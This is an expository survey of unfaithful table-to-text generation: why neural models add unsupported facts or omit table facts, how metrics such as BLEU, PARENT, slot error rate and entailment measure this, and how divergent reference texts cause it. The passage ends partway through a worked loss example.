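# Unfaithful generation in table-to-text models: why systems add unsupported content or omit table facts, and how training constraints try to prevent it

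## What a table-to-text model does and what counts as unfaithful

A table-to-text model takes a table, such as the infobox beside a Wikipedia article, and writes one or more sentences describing it. The broader term, data-to-text generation, also covers structured data that does not look like a table, such as triples (facts in the form subject, property, object) and slot lists (attributes with their values). *A Systematic Review of Data-to-Text NLG* (Osuji, Castro Ferreira and Davis, 2024) lists applications including weather forecasts, sports news, financial reports and health care.

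Early systems were pipelines of separate modules that selected the content, ordered it, chose the words and built the sentences, mostly with hand-written rules and templates. A template can print only what fills its slots, so this design almost guaranteed that the text matched the input, but the prose was stiff and each new domain needed new templates. Neural systems usually use one model for all of these steps, trained on pairs of tables and texts. Their prose is fluent, but it often includes statements the table doesn't support or omits facts it should include. Both are failures of faithfulness, the agreement of a text with its input table.

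### One infobox and its text

Tian, Narayan and colleagues (2019), in *Sticking to the Facts*, give a short example. Wikipedia's infobox for Frank Lino has these entries:

| Attribute | Value |
|---|---|
| Name | Frank Lino |
| Birth place | Gravesend, Brooklyn, New York, United States |
| Birth date | October 30, 1938 |
| Caption | FBI surveillance photo |

A record is an attribute paired with its value. The reference text is the human-written text paired with a table for training or scoring. Here it is the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article, which gives Lino's birth date and mentions Brooklyn. The sentence also identifies him as a caporegime in the Bonanno crime family who later became an informant, none of which is in the infobox.

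A standard neural model got the name, date and birthplace right but then ended the sentence with "is an American criminal defense attorney". The infobox has no record for occupation, and the closest thing to a source for the phrase is the word "FBI" in the photo caption.

### How the model produces a sentence

Neural text models work on sequences, so the first step is to turn the table into one. In *Towards Faithful Neural Table-to-Text Generation with Content-Matching Constraints*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) write each attribute name in angle brackets, followed by its value, one record after another. This can lose some of the table's structure, but a network built for graphs did not seem to help in their preliminary trials.

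The model then assigns a probability to a text $y = y_1, \dots, y_n$ given the table $T$, one word at a time:

$$P(y \mid T) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, T)$$

An encoder-decoder computes each factor. The encoder turns every position $s$ of the written-out table into a vector $\mathbf{s}_s$. The decoder keeps a vector $\mathbf{h}_t$ that summarises the sentence so far. Attention links the two: it compares $\mathbf{h}_t$ with each table position and produces weights $\alpha_{s,t}$ that sum to 1. In the version that Tian and colleagues start from, the weighted average of the table vectors is then added to the decoder's own vector,

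$$\mathbf{v}_t = \sum_s \alpha_{s,t}\,\mathbf{s}_s + \mathbf{h}_t ,$$

and the probability of each word in the vocabulary grows with the match between $\mathbf{v}_t$ and that word's vector. The Transformer, which Wang and colleagues use, has a more elaborate network with many layers of attention, but the product of word probabilities is the same. The sum matters for what follows. One term comes from the table and the other mainly from the preceding words, and nothing in the formula makes the table term prevail when the next word is a fact.

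Training sets the numbers inside the network. Maximum-likelihood training adjusts them so that the reference text gets the highest possible probability, which amounts to minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, T)$$

over all the training pairs. Every word enters this sum on the same terms. If the model gives the reference word a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.3, whether the word is "the" or "informant". Lebret, Grangier and Auli (2016), in *Neural Text Generation from Structured Data with Application to the Biography Domain*, pointed this out about their own model: the loss treats a wrong nationality or occupation as no worse than a wrong determiner. Nor does the loss depend on whether the table supports the reference word. For the Lino pair, training raises the probability of "Bonanno" given an infobox that does not contain it.

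The simplest way to generate a sentence from a trained model is to take the most probable word at each step. Beam search keeps the $K$ most probable partial sentences, extends each by a word, and keeps the best $K$ of the results, repeating until the sentences end. Lebret and colleagues got their best validation scores with $K = 5$, at roughly 200 milliseconds a sentence. Beam search finds more probable sentences than the simpler method, but they are more faithful only if the model assigns higher probabilities to sentences that match the table.

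Names and numbers pose a separate problem, because many of them are too rare to be in the model's vocabulary. Lebret and colleagues kept the 20,000 most frequent words, and "Parker-Rhodes", the surname in one of their examples, was not among them. A copy mechanism lets the decoder take such a word directly from the table. The version in *Get To The Point* (2017), a paper on summarisation, became a common part of table-to-text models, including the baseline that made Lino an attorney. It mixes two distributions:

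$$P(y_t) = p_{\text{gen}}\,P_{\text{vocab}}(y_t) + (1 - p_{\text{gen}}) \sum_{s:\,x_s = y_t} \alpha_{s,t}$$

Here $x_s$ is the word at table position $s$, and $p_{\text{gen}}$ is the probability of generating from the vocabulary instead of copying. The network recomputes $p_{\text{gen}}$ at each step. If $p_{\text{gen}}$ is 0.2 and 0.9 of the attention falls on "Gravesend", then "Gravesend" gets a probability of at least (1 − 0.2) × 0.9 = 0.72, even if it isn't in the vocabulary.

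Copying helps a great deal. In Lebret and colleagues' model, an earlier form of it raised the BLEU score, which measures the overlap of word sequences with the reference text, from 4.2 to 26.6 with the same information about the table. But copying guarantees only that a word is somewhere in the table. *Describing a Knowledge Base* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a copying model writes that the footballer Silvi Jan was "born 22". In the table, 22 is the number of matches Jan played for the Israeli national team.

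### Additions, omissions and wrong values

A text can be unfaithful to its table by adding something the table does not support, omitting a record it should have expressed, or giving a record the wrong value. Jan's birth date is a wrong value, and Lino's profession is an addition.

Additions and omissions often occur together. *Towards Faithful Neural Table-to-Text Generation* includes a text about the football player Willie Burden, whose table has nine records. The text says that Burden later became an academic and sports administrator, spent eight seasons in Calgary between 1974 and 1981, and had attended William G. Enloe High School, none of which is in the table. It also omits his birthplace (Raleigh, North Carolina) and North Carolina State University, which are both in the table.

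The same text gives Burden's age at death as 64. The table doesn't state that number either, but its dates of birth and death imply it, so it doesn't count as an addition. In *ToTTo*, Parikh, Wang and colleagues (2020) told annotators, roughly, that a phrase is supported if the cells or the titles around the table state it, or if it follows logically from them. The rule is easy to apply to ages and totals but harder to apply to looser inferences, and Parikh and colleagues found that their annotators often disagreed about verbs.

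Occupations are another hard case. The infobox of Frederick Parker-Rhodes lists research fields but no occupation, and the best model of Lebret and colleagues wrote "computer scientist", which they count as a correct inference. This is a short step from "computer science" under research fields, unlike the step from "FBI" to "criminal defense attorney". Deciding whether a table implies a statement is partly a matter of judgement, so any count of unsupported content depends on that judgement.

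The literature's usual word for unsupported content is hallucination. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, divide it according to its relation to the input:

- An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the input. Their example is a basketball report that gives the Houston Rockets' record as 18-4 when the table has 18 wins and 5 losses.
- An extrinsic hallucination goes beyond the input, which neither supports nor refutes it. The same example continues with the claim that Houston had won six of its last seven games, and the table has no data on earlier games.

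Wrong values are mostly intrinsic hallucinations, and additions are mostly extrinsic. A checker with only the table can show that 18-4 is wrong, but can show only that the winning streak lacks support. The scheme doesn't cover omissions, so a text with a single correct record contains no hallucination, however much it leaves out.

### Faithfulness is not factual truth

Faithfulness depends only on the table. Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE*, distinguish it from factuality, which is agreement with world knowledge. Their example is the record of a 45-year-old man with a persistent cough, a diagnosis of pneumonia, and treatment listed as "antibiotics". A sentence about a 21-year-old woman with a migraine would be neither faithful nor factual, while one saying that the 45-year-old man received antibiotics would be both. If a sentence says he received amoxicillin and is otherwise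 correct, Duong and colleagues class it as factual, because doctors commonly prescribe amoxicillin for pneumonia, but unfaithful, because the record does not name the drug.

Calling this "factual" is arguably too generous. General medical knowledge makes amoxicillin plausible, but it can't establish what this patient took, and if he took something else, the sentence is false. Readers are least likely to question plausible details, which is a good reason to judge the text against the table.

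An output can also be faithful to its table and still be false. Parker-Rhodes's infobox and the opening sentence of his Wikipedia article gave different months of birth, probably because someone had edited one and not the other. The models of Lebret and colleagues copied the infobox date, 21 November 1914, where the article had 21 March. Their output is faithful to the infobox even if that date is wrong.

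Ji and colleagues grant that adding true background knowledge can make a text more informative. But they describe the tolerance for hallucination in data-to-text work as very low, lower than in open-ended dialogue, where a system also has to keep the user engaged. A reader of a medical summary, for example, usually cannot tell which details came from the record.

### Why omission depends on the task

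Adding unsupported content is an error in any of these tasks, but omitting a record is an error only if the text was supposed to express it. For example, neither Lino's reference text nor the baseline's output mentions the photo caption, and it would be odd to count that as an error in either text.

*Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (Wiseman, Shieber and Rush, 2017) describes the older division of the problem into "what to say" and "how to say it". The first part is content selection, the choice of which records to mention. In some datasets the records are already selected, while in others the model has to select them. The same coverage, or share of records that a text expresses, can therefore be a failure on one dataset and a good result on another. Most of the faithfulness experiments discussed later use the six datasets below, which range from requiring no selection to requiring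 a great deal.

In **WebNLG**, the text must express every triple in the data, so a missing triple is always an error. Gardent, Shimorina and colleagues (2017), in *Creating Training Corpora for NLG Micro-Planning*, drew sets of one to seven triples from DBpedia, a database that volunteers extract from Wikipedia, and paid crowd workers to put them into words. Other workers then checked whether each text contained "all and only the information from the data". *The WebNLG Challenge* (Gardent, Shimorina and colleagues, 2017) describes a release with 25,298 pairs of data and text. Newer triple datasets keep much the same rule. *TailNLG* (2026), for example, let annotators skip a triple only if it made no sense, such as one stating that a thing is different from itself.

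WikiPerson comes close to requiring a model to state every value in the table. *Describing a Knowledge Base* created the dataset by matching tables from Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database, with Wikipedia articles about the same people. It then removed table values that were not found in the article and sentences that contained no table value. Nearly all the remaining values appear in the reference text, which is several sentences long, so it is reasonable to expect a model to cover them.

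**E2E** is less clear-cut. For *The E2E Dataset* (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2017), crowd workers described restaurants from three to eight attributes, such as food, price range and area. They were asked to express all the useful information but could skip values they thought unimportant. In a sample of 50 texts, 22% left something out, often just the fact that the place was a restaurant. *Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge* (2018) gives the full size as 6,039 inputs with 51,426 texts, and reports that workers saw pictures instead of written attributes for a fifth of the data. Some workers also added unsupported details. In one pair reprinted in *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks* (2026), the input lists "English" food at a "cheap" price, but the text mentions Tuscan beef for £10.50.

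**ToTTo** highlights the table cells that the model should describe. Parikh and colleagues paired Wikipedia tables with sentences that seemed to describe them. Annotators then highlighted the cells that supported each sentence, deleted unsupported phrases and fixed the grammar. The dataset has more than 120,000 training examples. The median table has 87 cells, of which 3 are highlighted. The model's job is to describe those 3 in one sentence, so it is correct to leave out the other 84.

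WikiBio doesn't specify which table facts the output should include. Lebret and colleagues built it from 728,321 English Wikipedia biographies, pairing each infobox with the first sentence of its article without any human check that the two matched. An infobox averages about 20 fields and the sentence about 26 words, so most sentences have to leave something out. The only guide to what belongs in them is what Wikipedia's editors usually include.

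**RotoWire** requires the most selection. Wiseman and colleagues paired about 4,900 professionally written summaries of basketball games, aimed at fantasy-league players, with the statistics of each game. Each game has 628 records on average, and each summary has about 337 words. A summary that included every record would be faithful but almost unreadable. Leaving out the final score would be a serious omission even if every sentence were correct. It is less clear whether a summary should include a substitute player's rebounds, and such cases are usually judged by what the human writer happened to mention.

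## How added and missing facts are measured

The most common automatic score also judges a text by what a human writer happened to mention. BLEU compares the generated text with its reference text by n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot\exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{4}\tfrac{1}{4}\log p_n\Big)$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the generated text's n-grams that also occur in the reference, and the brevity penalty BP lowers the score of a text shorter than the reference. The formula doesn't use the table, so if the reference contains a claim that the table doesn't support, a model that repeats the claim scores higher than one that leaves it out.

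Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019), in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, illustrate this with the infobox of Michael Dahlquist. It gives his dates and places of birth and death and his occupation, drummer. The reference sentence says that he was a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm, but the infobox doesn't mention the band. They scored three made-up sentences, each of which begins with his name and dates and ends as follows:

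| Ending | ROUGE | BLEU | PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| was a drummer in the California band Grateful Dead | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| was a drummer | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| was a drummer from Seattle, Washington | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.84 |

The Grateful Dead sentence is the only false one, but it has the highest BLEU score because it shares "in the" and "band" with the reference. A sentence that named Silkworm would have scored a perfect 1. ROUGE, another overlap score, gives the most informative correct sentence the lowest score.

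A model can raise its BLEU score by guessing facts that are missing from the table. Suppose references usually mention a profession that the infobox lacks. A correct guess raises BLEU. A wrong guess lowers the n-gram precision, but leaving the profession out shortens the text and may trigger the brevity penalty. Such references are common in WikiBio, where Dhingra and colleagues found that 62% contain information that is not in the table.

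### PARENT

Their alternative, PARENT, compares the generated text $G$ with both the reference $R$ and the table $T$. It starts from an estimate of whether the table supports an n-gram $g$. In the simplest version, this is the share of the n-gram's words that appear anywhere in the table, including in the attribute names:

$$w(g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[g_j \in T]$$

Precision counts an n-gram as correct if it is in the reference or if the table supports it, so it uses roughly the union of the two:

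$$E_p^n = \frac{\sum_{g \in G} \#_G(g)\,\big[\rho(g) + (1-\rho(g))\,w(g)\big]}{\sum_{g \in G}\#_G(g)}$$

$\#_G(g)$ is the number of times $g$ occurs in the generated text, and $\rho(g)$ is the share of those occurrences that have a match in the reference. As in BLEU, a geometric mean over $n = 1$ to $4$ gives the overall precision $E_p$.

Recall has two parts. Recall against the reference weights every reference n-gram by its support in the table, which amounts to using the intersection of the two:

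$$E_r^n(R) = \frac{\sum_{g \in R} \#_{G,R}(g)\,w(g)}{\sum_{g \in R}\#_R(g)\,w(g)}$$

where $\#_{G,R}(g)$ is the smaller of the counts in the two texts. The word "Silkworm" has a weight of 0, so a text loses almost nothing by leaving it out. Recall against the table asks how much of each of the $K$ records' values appears in the text, in the right order:

$$E_r(T) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\text{LCS}(r_k, G)}{|r_k|}$$

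LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence of words, and $|r_k|$ is the number of words in the value. PARENT combines the two recalls as $E_r = E_r(R)^{1-\lambda}\,E_r(T)^{\lambda}$. $E_r$ is high only if both recalls are high, so a bare list of table values doesn't score well. The weight $\lambda$ is larger when the reference covers little of the table, and averages 0.6 on WikiBio. The final score is the harmonic mean of $E_p$ and $E_r$, averaged over the test set.

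PARENT only partly fixes BLEU's problem, because its precision formula still counts an unsupported n-gram as correct if it matches the reference. Dhingra and colleagues accept this because a system is unlikely to produce "Silkworm" when the table doesn't contain it. That was reasonable for models trained only on WikiBio. But a large language model may have learned elsewhere which band Dahlquist played in. If it names the band, PARENT precision would count the name as fully correct even though the table doesn't support it.

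### How closely PARENT follows human judgement

To validate the metric, Dhingra and colleagues collected outputs from 16 models on 1,100 WikiBio tables. About 500 crowd workers made 8,800 comparisons between pairs of texts, choosing the better summary on naturalness, faithfulness and informativeness together. From these choices the researchers computed a human score for each model and then its correlation with each automatic score. They did this separately for four very different systems and for 13 settings of one copying model. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement:

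| Metric | Four systems | 13 settings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.518 | −0.585 | −0.034 |
| BLEU | 0.548 | 0.407 | 0.478 |
| BLEU with table values as extra references | 0.688 | 0.587 | 0.638 |
| F-score of facts extracted from the text | 0.753 | 0.763 | 0.758 |
| PARENT with word overlap | 0.912 | 0.763 | 0.838 |

Because ROUGE's correlation is negative, using it to tune the copying model would tend to lead to a worse setting. Both table-based parts of PARENT seem necessary, since its average correlation dropped to 0.168 without the support estimate $w(g)$ and to 0.328 without recall against the table. The workers also preferred the copying model's output to the human references, presumably because they were told to penalize unsupported information even if it was true.

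BLEU did no better when the researchers restricted the test to references that contained only supported information. For the 13 settings, its correlation was worst on these references. They tended to leave out much of the table, so BLEU penalised systems that reported more of it. On WebNLG, where references cover the data much better, the gap between BLEU and PARENT was smaller. BLEU's correlation with ratings of meaning was 0.775, compared with 0.877 for a PARENT variant based on word co-occurrence.

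These correlations are based on 4 and 13 data points, and the human score mixes faithfulness with style. PARENT is also much weaker on individual texts than on whole systems. For pairs of texts, its ranking matched the worker's choice about 60% of the time, compared with 56% for BLEU and 50% for random guessing.

### A worked example with PARENT-T and slot error rate

Wang and colleagues wanted a score for faithfulness alone, so they removed the reference from PARENT. The result, PARENT-T, has this precision for each n-gram length:

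$$E_p^n = \frac{\sum_{g \in G} \#_G(g)\,w(g)}{\sum_{g \in G} \#_G(g)}$$

Its recall is $E_r(T)$ from above, and the score is again the harmonic mean of the two.

Slot error rate doesn't look at n-grams at all. It counts errors in the facts and divides by the number of values in the input:

$$\text{SER} = \frac{\text{added} + \text{missing} + \text{wrong}}{\text{values in the input}}$$

Take a cut-down version of Dahlquist's infobox with four records, and assume that the text should express all of them:

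| Attribute | Value |
|---|---|
| Name | Michael Dahlquist |
| Born | Seattle |
| Died | Skokie |
| Occupation | drummer |

Let the generated sentence be "Michael Dahlquist, born in Seattle, was a drummer in Silkworm". Ignoring punctuation and capitals, it has ten words. Five of them (Michael, Dahlquist, born, Seattle, drummer) are in the table, so the precision for single words is 5/10 = 0.5. There are nine two-word sequences. "Michael Dahlquist" has a support of 1, "born in" has 0.5 and "was a" has 0. The nine values add up to 4.5, which again gives 0.5. The eight three-word sequences add up to 4 (0.5) and the seven four-word sequences to 3.25 (0.464). The geometric mean is

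$$E_p = (0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.464)^{1/4} \approx 0.49$$

Three of the four values appear in full, so recall is 0.75, and

$$\text{PARENT-T} = \frac{2 \times 0.49 \times 0.75}{0.49 + 0.75} \approx 0.59$$

For the slot error rate, a reader finds one added fact (Silkworm) and one missing value (Skokie), so SER = 2/4 = 50%. Small changes to the sentence show where the two measures go wrong:

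| Change | PARENT-T (higher is better) | SER (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 50% |
| "in Silkworm" removed | 0.65 | 25% |
| "was a drummer" becomes "played the drums" | 0.43 | 50% |
| "Seattle" becomes "Skokie" | 0.59 | 75% |

Removing the unsupported band raises PARENT-T only slightly. Precision is just 0.57 even though the sentence is now entirely faithful, because "in", "was" and "a" aren't in the table. The score is therefore useful for comparing systems but doesn't give the share of a text that is supported. The paraphrase lowers the score far more than the invented band does, although it hardly changes the meaning.

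Replacing Seattle with Skokie gives the person's birthplace as the place of death, but the PARENT-T score doesn't change. This is because both words are in the table and the formula doesn't account for which attribute each belongs to. A careful reader counts one wrong value, one missing value and one addition.

Slot error rate is reliable only if the person or program counting the errors is accurate. A script that searched for the four values would find exactly one missing both before and after the swap. It would also count the drummer as missing from the paraphrase, and it would miss Silkworm, which is not on its list. Researchers can write good matching rules for a narrow domain such as E2E's restaurants, but this is much harder for biographies. The measure also needs a fixed list of facts that the text should contain. On WikiBio, a good one-sentence summary would have a high slot error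 rate because it leaves out most of the infobox.

Metrics can also misclassify legitimate inferences as unsupported. PARENT-T does this with Willie Burden's age at death, 64, and a simple slot matcher would too.

### Counting entities

Most of the words in a sentence don't state facts, so Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Faithfulness in Open Domain Table-to-text Generation from an Entity-centric View*, look only at entities such as people, places, organisations and dates. A standard tool finds the entities in a text, and matching rules align them with the table's values. A record is covered if its value appears exactly in the text, or if an entity in the text is a shortened form of it. An entity that matches no record counts as hallucinated. For $N$ pairs of tables and texts,

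$$P_{\text{cover}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p_j, \qquad R_{\text{hallu}} = \frac{\sum_j h_j}{\sum_j l_j}$$

where $p_j$ is the share of records that text $j$ covers, $h_j$ is its number of hallucinated entities and $l_j$ is its length in words. In the Dahlquist sentence, coverage is 3/4 and the hallucination ratio is 1/10, since "Silkworm" is the only entity without a match.

Measuring added and missing facts separately is useful because a model can improve on one while getting worse on the other. Liu and colleagues compared an older copying model with BART, a pretrained model, on WikiPerson. BART had higher BLEU (31.2 versus 23.6) and coverage (98.3% versus 88.6%), but also a higher hallucination ratio (0.099 versus 0.091). BART's texts averaged about 82 words, so its ratio amounts to around eight unmatched entities per text.

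Three annotators checked the metric's decisions on 400 pairs and agreed with 95.2% of the coverage decisions and 93.7% of the hallucination decisions. For hallucination, they judged only the entities that the metric had already flagged, so the second figure measures false alarms but not missed errors. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the metric may miss hallucinations that aren't entities. It would probably miss "criminal defense attorney", the profession invented for Frank Lino, because an occupation is not a named entity. It would also miss the swap of Seattle and Skokie.

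### Entailment in two directions

A classifier for natural language inference (NLI) estimates whether one text implies another, which should help with paraphrases. Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent (2026), in *XQDT*, describe a version that works in both directions. Templates first turn each record $r_k$ into a short sentence, such as "Michael Dahlquist was born in Seattle". The classifier then gives

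$$S_{\text{precision}} = P(T \Rightarrow G), \qquad S_{\text{recall}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}P(G \Rightarrow r_k)$$

Low precision suggests that the text contains something the table doesn't imply, and low recall suggests that it omits table facts. When a dataset's texts are meant to cover only part of each table, researchers have to drop the recall direction or restrict it to the chosen records. The precision direction gives one probability for the whole text, so it doesn't identify the unsupported phrase, and a text with one error can score as badly as a text with five.

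### A case where BLEU and entailment move apart

Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation*, measured both kinds of score on the same outputs. They compared two diffusion language models, MDLM (0.6 billion parameters) and LLaDA (8 billion), with two older models that write from left to right, GPT-2 (117 million) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion). A diffusion language model starts from a row of masked words and fills them in over many steps, using the context on both sides.

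The data were 500 validation examples from ToTTo. Each prompt contained an instruction, the target table and 0, 1, 3, 5 or 10 demonstrations, which are other tables with their reference texts. According to the appendix, the demonstrations were the training tables most similar to the target. The researchers also fine-tuned LLaDA on 5,000 examples with QLoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Their entailment score is the average probability that the table implies the text, so it doesn't measure omissions.

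| Demonstrations | LLaDA: BLEU | LLaDA: entailment | Fine-tuned: BLEU | Fine-tuned: entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.25 | 0.781 | 12.09 | 0.726 |
| 1 | 21.54 | 0.623 | 24.15 | 0.355 |
| 3 | 21.83 | 0.615 | 23.28 | 0.531 |
| 5 | 21.96 | 0.516 | 23.91 | 0.527 |
| 10 | 20.73 | 0.565 | 21.99 | 0.552 |

Increasing the number of demonstrations from zero to five raised LLaDA's BLEU from 11.3 to 22.0, while entailment fell from 0.78 to 0.52. Nearly all of the BLEU gain came from the first demonstration. Someone choosing a setting by BLEU would pick five demonstrations, the setting with the lowest entailment.

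Fine-tuning LLaDA gave the best BLEU in the study, 24.15, but did not improve grounding. With one demonstration, the fine-tuned version had far lower entailment than the original, and the average probability of a contradiction rose from 0.013 to 0.068. Both differences were statistically significant, but the gain in BLEU was not when the researchers compared the outputs sentence by sentence. With five or ten demonstrations, the two versions had about the same entailment, so only the one-demonstration results clearly suggest that fine-tuning harmed faithfulness. Models other than LLaDA had much lower best BLEU scores, between 4.6 and 7.9.

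Merimi and colleagues also labelled by hand 30 outputs from each of four models, generated with three demonstrations. About 14 of LLaDA's outputs (47%) were faithful, compared with about 8 (27%) after fine-tuning. The share that replaced one entity with another rose from 23% to 40%. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo produced no faithful texts and often drifted off the topic. The samples are too small to estimate the rates precisely, and GPT-Neo's three error categories add up to only 64%, even though none of its outputs was faithful.

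The treatment of the input matters more. Merimi and colleagues kept only the highlighted cells of each table, whereas ToTTo's annotators also accepted information from the surrounding titles. One input lists the year 2016, the film *Kids in Love* and the role Evelyn, but does not name an actor. The reference says that Alma Jodorowsky played Evelyn. The table probably came from Jodorowsky's own page, whose title would have supplied the name. LLaDA wrote "Maisie Williams", and the fine-tuned version wrote "Colin Hanks". In a second example, from the filmography of the Indian actor Mohanlal, the input also lacks the actor's name, and the same kind of error occurs.

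If this is common in the sample, the demonstrations taught the models to name a person the input doesn't mention. That would raise BLEU, because the sentences would be closer to the references, and lower entailment, because the models would be inventing names. The paper doesn't report how often this happens, so it is unclear how much of the drop would remain if the titles were restored.

The entailment score can also be misleading. Without demonstrations, GPT-2 had a BLEU score of only 3.45 but an entailment score of 0.518, about the same as LLaDA with five demonstrations, possibly because a text that merely repeats the table is easy to entail. Merimi and colleagues caution that fluent texts with a subtly wrong name can still score fairly well. They also limit their conclusions to these models, which they could run on one laptop GPU, and larger systems might behave differently.

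### Labelling each fact

A single score can't tell a developer what to fix. XQDT, the metric of Efimov-Zhang and colleagues, uses a fine-tuned language model to label every triple in the data as correct, incorrect or omitted, and to list extra facts that appear only in the text. The counts then give

$$P = \frac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct} + \text{extra} + \text{incorrect}}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct} + \text{omitted} + \text{incorrect}}$$

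In their example, the data contain five facts about Marie Curie. The text correctly gives her birth year, her field and her discovery of radium, but it gives her birthplace as Krakow instead of Warsaw and omits the year of her death. It also adds her move to Paris and her husband Pierre, neither of which is in the data. Three of the six facts in the text match the data, so precision is 3/6, or 0.50. Those three are out of five facts in the data, so recall is 3/5, or 0.60. The slot error rate divides the four errors (one wrong fact, one omission and two additions) by the five facts in the data, which gives 80%.

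No large set of texts with such labels existed, so the researchers made one by altering matched pairs of data and text from WebNLG and E2E. Deleting a triple but keeping the text leaves an extra fact in the text. Adding a related triple creates an omission, and swapping a triple's subject and object creates an incorrect fact. In a manual check of 180 examples, 169 had the intended error, but 26 also contained errors that the labels missed.

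Extra facts were the hardest to detect. On the artificial WebNLG errors, a 14-billion-parameter version had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 97 for omitted and incorrect facts and 81 for extra ones. The model can copy an omitted triple from the data, but it has to find an extra fact in the text and write it as a triple. Prompted language-model judges seem to have a related weakness, since *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) found that their faithfulness scores mostly reflect contradictions and corrupted names.

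On a set of WebNLG texts with human precision and recall scores, the 8-billion-parameter version of XQDT had correlations of about 0.89 with both, compared with 0.73 for the two-directional entailment score. The 14-billion-parameter version had correlations of only 0.60 and 0.65, although it did slightly better on the artificial errors. It may have overfitted to the patterns in those errors.

The results were less favourable when the metrics were compared with human labels for E2E outputs. XQDT and the entailment score were both good at finding texts with missing information (F1 of 76 and 78), but poor at finding texts with additions (23 and 32). The annotators hardly agreed on additions, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.10, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so it is hard to tell how much of the poor performance on additions is due to the metrics.

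### Checking claims with logic or code

Formal logic defines both errors more precisely. If the data and the text are written as logical formulas, the text adds nothing when it follows from the data, and omits nothing when the data follow from it. van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, proposed a logic-based classification of hallucination and omission to bring together the field's competing definitions. Calò (2026), in *Automatically Expressing the Meaning of Logical Formulae in Natural Language*, reports the first attempt to apply such a framework to real data-to-text domains. Human annotators reached only low to modest accuracy, depending on the domain, while language models showed some promise. This is a problem for evaluation in general, because most of the metrics above are trusted because they agree with human annotators.

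Code can settle claims about a whole table that no single cell states. In Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, four language models wrote 20 statements about each of 100 synthetic tables, using words like "all", "some" and "most". The same model then turned every statement into a short Python function, with access to the column names but not the cell values, and the program ran it on the table. For "most people over 70 are self-employed or retired", let $A$ be the rows for people over 70 and $B$ the rows for people who are self-employed or retired. The statement is true if

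$$|A \cap B| > \tfrac{1}{2}|A|$$

A text can use the table's own words and still misstate its facts. Every statement by the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, referred only to names and values in the table, but the code found just 49% of them true. For the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, 94% of statements were true.

Human annotators agreed with the code on 91.2% of the statements in a sample of 120 tables. Of the 211 disagreements, 172 were true statements that the code had marked false, so the method tends to underestimate faithfulness. Some functions treated "most" as "all", and others rejected "X or Y" when only one of the two held. Agreement ranged from 80% for the smallest model to 97.5% for the largest. Because each model checked its own statements, poor code further lowered the measured faithfulness of weak models.

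The method works best when a claim corresponds to columns in the table, and it is less useful for omissions. Eida and colleagues measure coverage by the share of rows and columns that the statements refer to. All four models covered at least 92% of the rows, but a single sentence about "all patients" refers to every row even if it leaves out many important facts.

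## Reference texts that say more than the table

The best-documented cause of additions is the training data. Many reference texts contain claims that their tables don't support, and a model trained on those texts learns to make similar claims. Researchers call a mismatch between a table and its reference text "divergence", a term that also covers table facts the text leaves out.

### How automatic pairing creates divergence

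Reference texts often diverge from their tables when a program pairs tables with texts written independently of them. The editor of a Wikipedia biography can use anything known about the person, and someone else may have filled in the infobox. In WikiBio, which Lebret and colleagues built this way, the average sentence has 26.1 tokens (words and punctuation marks), of which only 9.5 also occur in the infobox. Many of the others are words like "was" and "the", so these averages don't show how many sentences contain unsupported claims.

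Dhingra and colleagues found that 62% of the reference texts they checked contained information that a reader could not infer from the infobox. Three crowd workers judged each reference, and the majority view counted. Their agreement was only fair (Fleiss' kappa of 0.30), partly because they had different ideas of what a table implies, so the true rate could be somewhat higher or lower.

Cleaning ToTTo gave a second estimate, for other kinds of tables. Parikh and colleagues first used a program to match sentences with tables by shared numbers, shared cell values or hyperlinks. Annotators found that about 30% of the sentences had no support in the table at all. They usually had to delete part of the others, which cut the average sentence from 26.6 tokens to 15.9. One original sentence mentions the sprinter Gabriele Becker's German under-23 100 m title, but the table lists only her international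 competitions.

Automatic filtering can leave much unsupported content in the references. Wang and colleagues' filter for WikiPerson kept any sentence with at least one table value, including whatever else the sentence mentioned. The references cover 99.3% of the table records, but Liu and colleagues counted 0.096 unmatched entities per word, which is eight or nine in an average text of 88 words.

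### Why maximum-likelihood training teaches additions

Maximum-likelihood training gives the lowest loss to a model that adds a claim exactly as often as the references do. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that 1,000 training infoboxes give a person's name and dates but no occupation. In 600 of the references, the sentence ends by calling the person a politician. The other 400 don't mention a profession. If nothing in the infobox distinguishes the two groups, the model has to use the same probability $p$ of adding "politician" for all 1,000. Its average loss on this choice is

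$$L(p) = -0.6\ln p - 0.4\ln(1-p)$$

The derivative is zero when $0.6/p = 0.4/(1-p)$, which gives $p = 0.6$.

| Probability of adding "politician" | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.77 |
| 0.1 | 1.42 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 |

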